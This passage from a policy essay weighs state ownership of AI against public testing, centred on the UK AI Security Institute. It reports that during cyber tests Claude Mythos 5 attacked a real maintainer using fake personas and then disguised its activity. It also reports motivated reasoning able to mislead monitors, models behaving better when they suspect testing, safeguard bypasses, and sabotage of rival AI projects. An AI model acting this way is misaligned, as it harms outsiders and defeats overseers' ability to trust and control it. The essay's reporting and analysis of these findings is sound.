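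A state could therefore own shares in AI companies and still regulate them properly if it kept the two roles separate. That separation would have to withstand pressure from a president who controlled both. The AI fund would also be far larger relative to the economy than federal oil income ever was.

### The opponents' case

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both full nationalisation and partial stakes. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that a government that owned shares in some companies would end up deciding which companies deserved to succeed. He thinks broad taxes and general regulation could deal with the same problems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that nationalisation would speed up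 the merging of corporate and government power and might lead to Chinese-style social control.

The Pentagon dispute gives some support to Sacks's warning, because one of the limits Hegseth wanted to remove concerned mass surveillance. It also shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a private company without owning any of it. Wilkins and Tucker reply to critics of public equity that the real question is whether the public will have any say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They point out that many European and Asian countries hold shares in important companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. These examples make partial state ownership look ordinary, but the two carmakers don't show how a state shareholder would handle a dangerous new technology.

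*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) responds to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who argued that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology and that the state should control it in a similar way. Khanna replies that inspectors can guard uranium, but AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread around the world. He divides the industry into frontier models, the chips and data centres they run on, and the thousands of small companies that build applications. The safety argument applies mainly to the frontier models, and he accepts that the nuclear comparison has some force there, because training them takes data centres so large that a government could find and guard them.

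Even at the frontier, Khanna expects nationalisation to produce AI that is safer but slower to develop and less capable. He means this as an objection, but someone who thinks private developers are moving too fast would see slower development as a reason in favour, provided that foreign developers did not take the lead. He would prefer the state to act as a referee and to provide places where companies can test new tools. If the state owned some of those companies, it would have trouble persuading anyone that it was impartial.

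### One national project

Some people want the government to lead the AI race rather than slow it down. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. It recommended giving AI, cloud and data centre companies multi-year contracts and giving their supplies the highest priority.

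Under this plan, private companies would build the models with government money, which is closer to a subsidy than to public ownership. The commission wanted American leadership and attached no safety conditions to the money. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a modest subsidy to one developer usually made the race less safe. A subsidy to all the leading American companies would help each of them compete with the others as well as with China.

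In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American crash programme would provoke the rivals it was meant to defeat. They reason that the first country to build an AI far more capable than people might be able to disarm all the others, so its rivals would not wait for it to succeed. They could steal its methods, corrupt its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres, which are too large to hide. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this threat to deter any country from trying to dominate through AI, much as the prospect of retaliation deters nuclear attacks.

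This argument has weak points. Governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is, especially if progress comes from better methods rather than bigger data centres, and a government that guesses wrong might attack too early or too late. China would have the same reason to sabotage a private American company that was about to succeed, so the argument counts against any open bid for dominance, by the government or a company, although a project publicly tied to a president would be harder to mistake for ordinary business.

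This objection fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Merging the two leaders reduced the risk only because the next rival was far behind. If news of the merger made that rival work harder and raise its capability from 0.4 to 0.7, the merged project's lead would shrink to 0.3 and the risk would return to its pre-merger level of 70 per cent.

Forethought, a research organisation, weighed up centralisation in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western competitors, so it might be able to slow down, but it might also cause China to speed up. It could have better protection against theft, but it would be a more valuable target, and a government could also help several companies protect themselves. Forethought found the effects on racing and security uncertain. It was more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because the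 few people in charge would control the most capable AI and nobody else in the West would have anything comparable. For that reason it leaned against centralisation.

The Pentagon dispute shows that this concern is practical. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere, but it forced Hegseth to state publicly what he wanted, and two courts examined whether he had acted legally. If there had been a single national project, no separate company could have refused.

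In *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would inspect each country's regulation of AI. Countries would have a strong reason to cooperate because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and could deny them to countries without approved rules. Belfield expects such a project to be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than one led by a single state or by large technology companies.

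Shared ownership would make it harder for one government to remove a safety limit, if each member had a veto over how the others used the models. It might also slow the partnership down, and each member would worry that another was keeping a private project in reserve. The United States would have to accept from its allies the kind of restriction it refused from Anthropic. Its allies would have to rely on American companies and chips, and seven European countries have just founded a laboratory partly to reduce that reliance.

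## Public testing without a public model: the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, tests frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before release. It has no frontier model of its own. If a public tester can improve safety as much as a public developer could, the safety argument for public ownership is much weaker.

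### Money, staff and access

Rishi Sunak's government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers evidently set its agenda, so it is exposed to political capture like any other part of a government department.

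Lockwood doubted that governments could attract top AI researchers. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had taken on 23 researchers since October and recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford. By May it had more than 30 technical staff. This recruitment weakens Lockwood's objection, although testing a model takes far fewer people than building one.

Developers give the institute access voluntarily. It tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and has since made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and for some studies it can read a model's complete written reasoning. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, and in July 2026 it worked with its American counterpart to examine the Chinese model Kimi K3.

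No law requires developers to submit a model to the institute or to wait for its test results before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute got access later, since it included the model in a study published in October.

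Early access does not let the institute delay a release either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI began the public release on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and the institute published its findings 25 days later. Whatever it had told OpenAI in private, the institute could not block the release the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep TVA's reactors shut.

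The institute's clearest influence has been on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response instead of only fixing the specific vulnerability. This is the company's own account, and the change did not require it to give up a product. But it is a direct example of a public body making a private model safer without needing a competing model of its own.

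### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking AI agents to break in and find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

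In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and created fake people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had made the attacks possible by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The attacks began on 25 July, and the institute noticed them on 28 July only because its general security system picked up traffic to an anonymity network. It then stopped every run within an hour.

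The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic had paused all its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, according to Forkast. The institute's agents still had open internet access two days after that pause, which makes the lapse look worse. The institute has admitted that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

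Private testing had failed in a similar way. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations during tests it ran with Irregular, a private evaluation company. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Public ownership of the test therefore doesn't explain the institute's failure, though it didn't prevent that failure either.

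The institute was much more open about its mistake than the nuclear weapons sites were about theirs. It published its account on 4 August, a week after it discovered the attacks, and planned an independent review by METR. It also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The October investigation

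The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, of the kind it uses during long tasks, and inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

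Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers stopped it and asked, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often justified itself with bad evidence. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

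They also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
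| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A table like this is close to what yardstick competition requires, because a public body that sells no models has given rival products the same test. But the scores are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models suspected they were in a safety test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which could explain why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. A public developer would have the same difficulty showing that its own model was safer.

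Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely and promising its own investigation. Anthropic cooperated closely with the institute, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. The company published its findings on the same day as the institute, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

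The institute probably did not cause Anthropic's later models to behave better. Anthropic had already discovered similar attacks in its own tests, and it released Mythos 5.1 within about five weeks of the institute's first report, which left little time to retrain it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

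The incident had a more visible effect on politicians. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said in August that the institute's disclosure had made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year.

### The hardest simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, spending five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

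*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models broke in when the institute first tested them.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

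A setup error had given the models more initial access than the institute intended, and nobody was defending the network. The error makes it harder to say how either model would do against a properly configured network, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between them if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

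Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had reached a more reassuring conclusion in September, when the model did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The two results may be compatible, because the targets differed and one contained the setup error. But anyone who relied on the private test alone might have underestimated the model.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model, two weeks before the institute published its findings, so the publication did not prompt OpenAI to recognise the danger. However, the institute had finished its tests on 13 November, before the launch, and early results may have reached the company in time to influence the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the findings as support for OpenAI's own assessment.

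OpenAI had also strengthened its protections by then. In September it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute provided independent confirmation, which matters because a developer's statements about its own product can be both a warning and an advertisement. The National Cyber Security Centre used the result to tell organisations to reassess their defences immediately, which benefits the public even if OpenAI changes nothing.

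### Whether expertise requires building

Vincent and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nothing could replace building AI. The institute's work supports part of that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they lacked the information about the training to confirm this.

A developer could investigate by training two versions of a model that differ only in how they are rewarded. If only one version invented excuses for attacking people, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause. The developer could also measure how much fixing the problem reduced the model's capability. A regulator would need that figure to judge whether a company was exaggerating a precaution's effect on capability, and a tester who sees only the finished model cannot calculate it.

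However, the British government would not have filled this gap by training its own model. It would have known how that model learned and had a better idea of what to ask Anthropic for, but Anthropic's training records would still have been private. To learn what had gone wrong with Mythos 5, the government would still have needed access to Anthropic's training data, rewards and earlier versions of the model.

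The institute also studies how training affects a model's safety, which goes beyond testing finished models. It has worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how attackers can corrupt a model through its training data, and has studied whether removing dangerous data from the training of biological AI models makes them safer. Researchers can run many such experiments without building a frontier model, by using small models or retraining open-weight ones.

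Open-weight models are also closer to the frontier than most public ones. The institute estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Apertus is much further behind. A government could therefore get practical experience with nearly current models sooner by retraining somebody else's model than by building its own. It would learn less about the earliest stages of training, and it still couldn't study dangers that appear only at the frontier.

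Outside testers have learned a good deal without any of this. The institute can measure a model's capabilities, find ways around its safeguards and compare what it says with what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, one before release, for signs that they would sabotage safety research. In July 2026 the institute also described its attempts to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models internally.

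Vincent and colleagues' argument holds for diagnosing and repairing a model, but not for regulation as a whole. A regulator can decide that a model is too dangerous to release without knowing exactly why it behaves as it does.

### Published comparisons

Private organisations can publish safety comparisons too. In its September assessment, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate hacking skills. The average success rate rose from 94 per cent for Sol to 100 per cent for Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It hardly changed for evasion, rising from 51 to 52 per cent.

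These figures help a regulator judge how much damage someone could do by misusing a model. However, they compare only two products from one company and do not show how often either would attack someone unprompted. Buyers also have little reason to punish a developer whose model attacks strangers, so a ranking of that behaviour would probably need a regulator's backing.

Rankings also depend on what the tester measures. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, but it often continued the attack when the researchers recreated the July incident. A developer can advertise whichever result makes its model look better. Neither Irregular nor the institute is fully independent of the companies whose models it tests. Irregular has also run tests with Anthropic, so it has a working relationship to protect. The institute has no customers, but it could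 lose its access to unreleased models.

### Disclosure by law

California has tried to make developers disclose more without owning a model or testing any itself. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for companies to publish more about their models, and for whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Some of the report's contributors also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the report and the index are not independent evidence that disclosure works.

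SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted much of this. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on their assessments when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report serious dangers from retaliation, which people at both TVA and OpenAI had feared. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

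The law has two main weaknesses as a yardstick. Developers write their own safety plans and choose most of their own tests, so their results are hard to compare, whereas American water systems report against the same limits. The law also does not require outside testing, which Bommasani and colleagues treated as an important way to check what companies disclose. A stronger law could require every frontier developer to take the same tests, run by an outside body, and to publish the results.

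SB 53 also planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to support research and give people outside the largest companies access to computing power. The law set up a group to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. CalCompute could train public models or support safety research, but the law's disclosure rules apply whether or not the cluster is built.

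### The Senate draft

Federal law may go further than California's. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Developers would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a company's model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

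Senate Republican leader John Thune was leading the talks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could replace the disclosure rules in SB 53 before there has been much time to see whether they work.

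The power to block a release would give developers a much stronger reason to fix problems before submitting a model. Suppose a one-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales, and a regulator would have a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious fault and imposing that delay. The developer would gain by spending up to $100 million to remove the fault first. If a voluntary tester found the same fault, the developer would lose sales only if publicity drove customers away.

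A government could also use the same power for political ends. An administration that punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use might block a company's model for reasons unrelated to safety. Courts would offer some protection, but the two rulings on Anthropic show that they can disagree about how much freedom the government has.

### Cost and speed

A testing institute costs far less than a frontier developer. The British taskforce launched with £100 million, roughly what OpenAI's chief executive said it had cost to train GPT-4 in the same period. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than 600 times as much. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network would cost about $2,000 at the median price, excluding staff and the five months of construction.

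Testing is also quicker to start. By February 2024, about three months after its launch, the institute had begun testing models before their release. The Swiss universities released Apertus almost two years after announcing the initiative behind it in December 2023. Europe's new joint laboratory has yet to start work.

These savings are possible because private companies have already paid to build the models. A testing institute does not provide an alternative supplier, so it cannot give a government independence from American and Chinese developers. It can also do little if the companies stop cooperating and no law requires them to.

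Tests can also become outdated as models improve. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so if a harder network takes another five months to build, the institute may have no adequate test for models released in the meantime.
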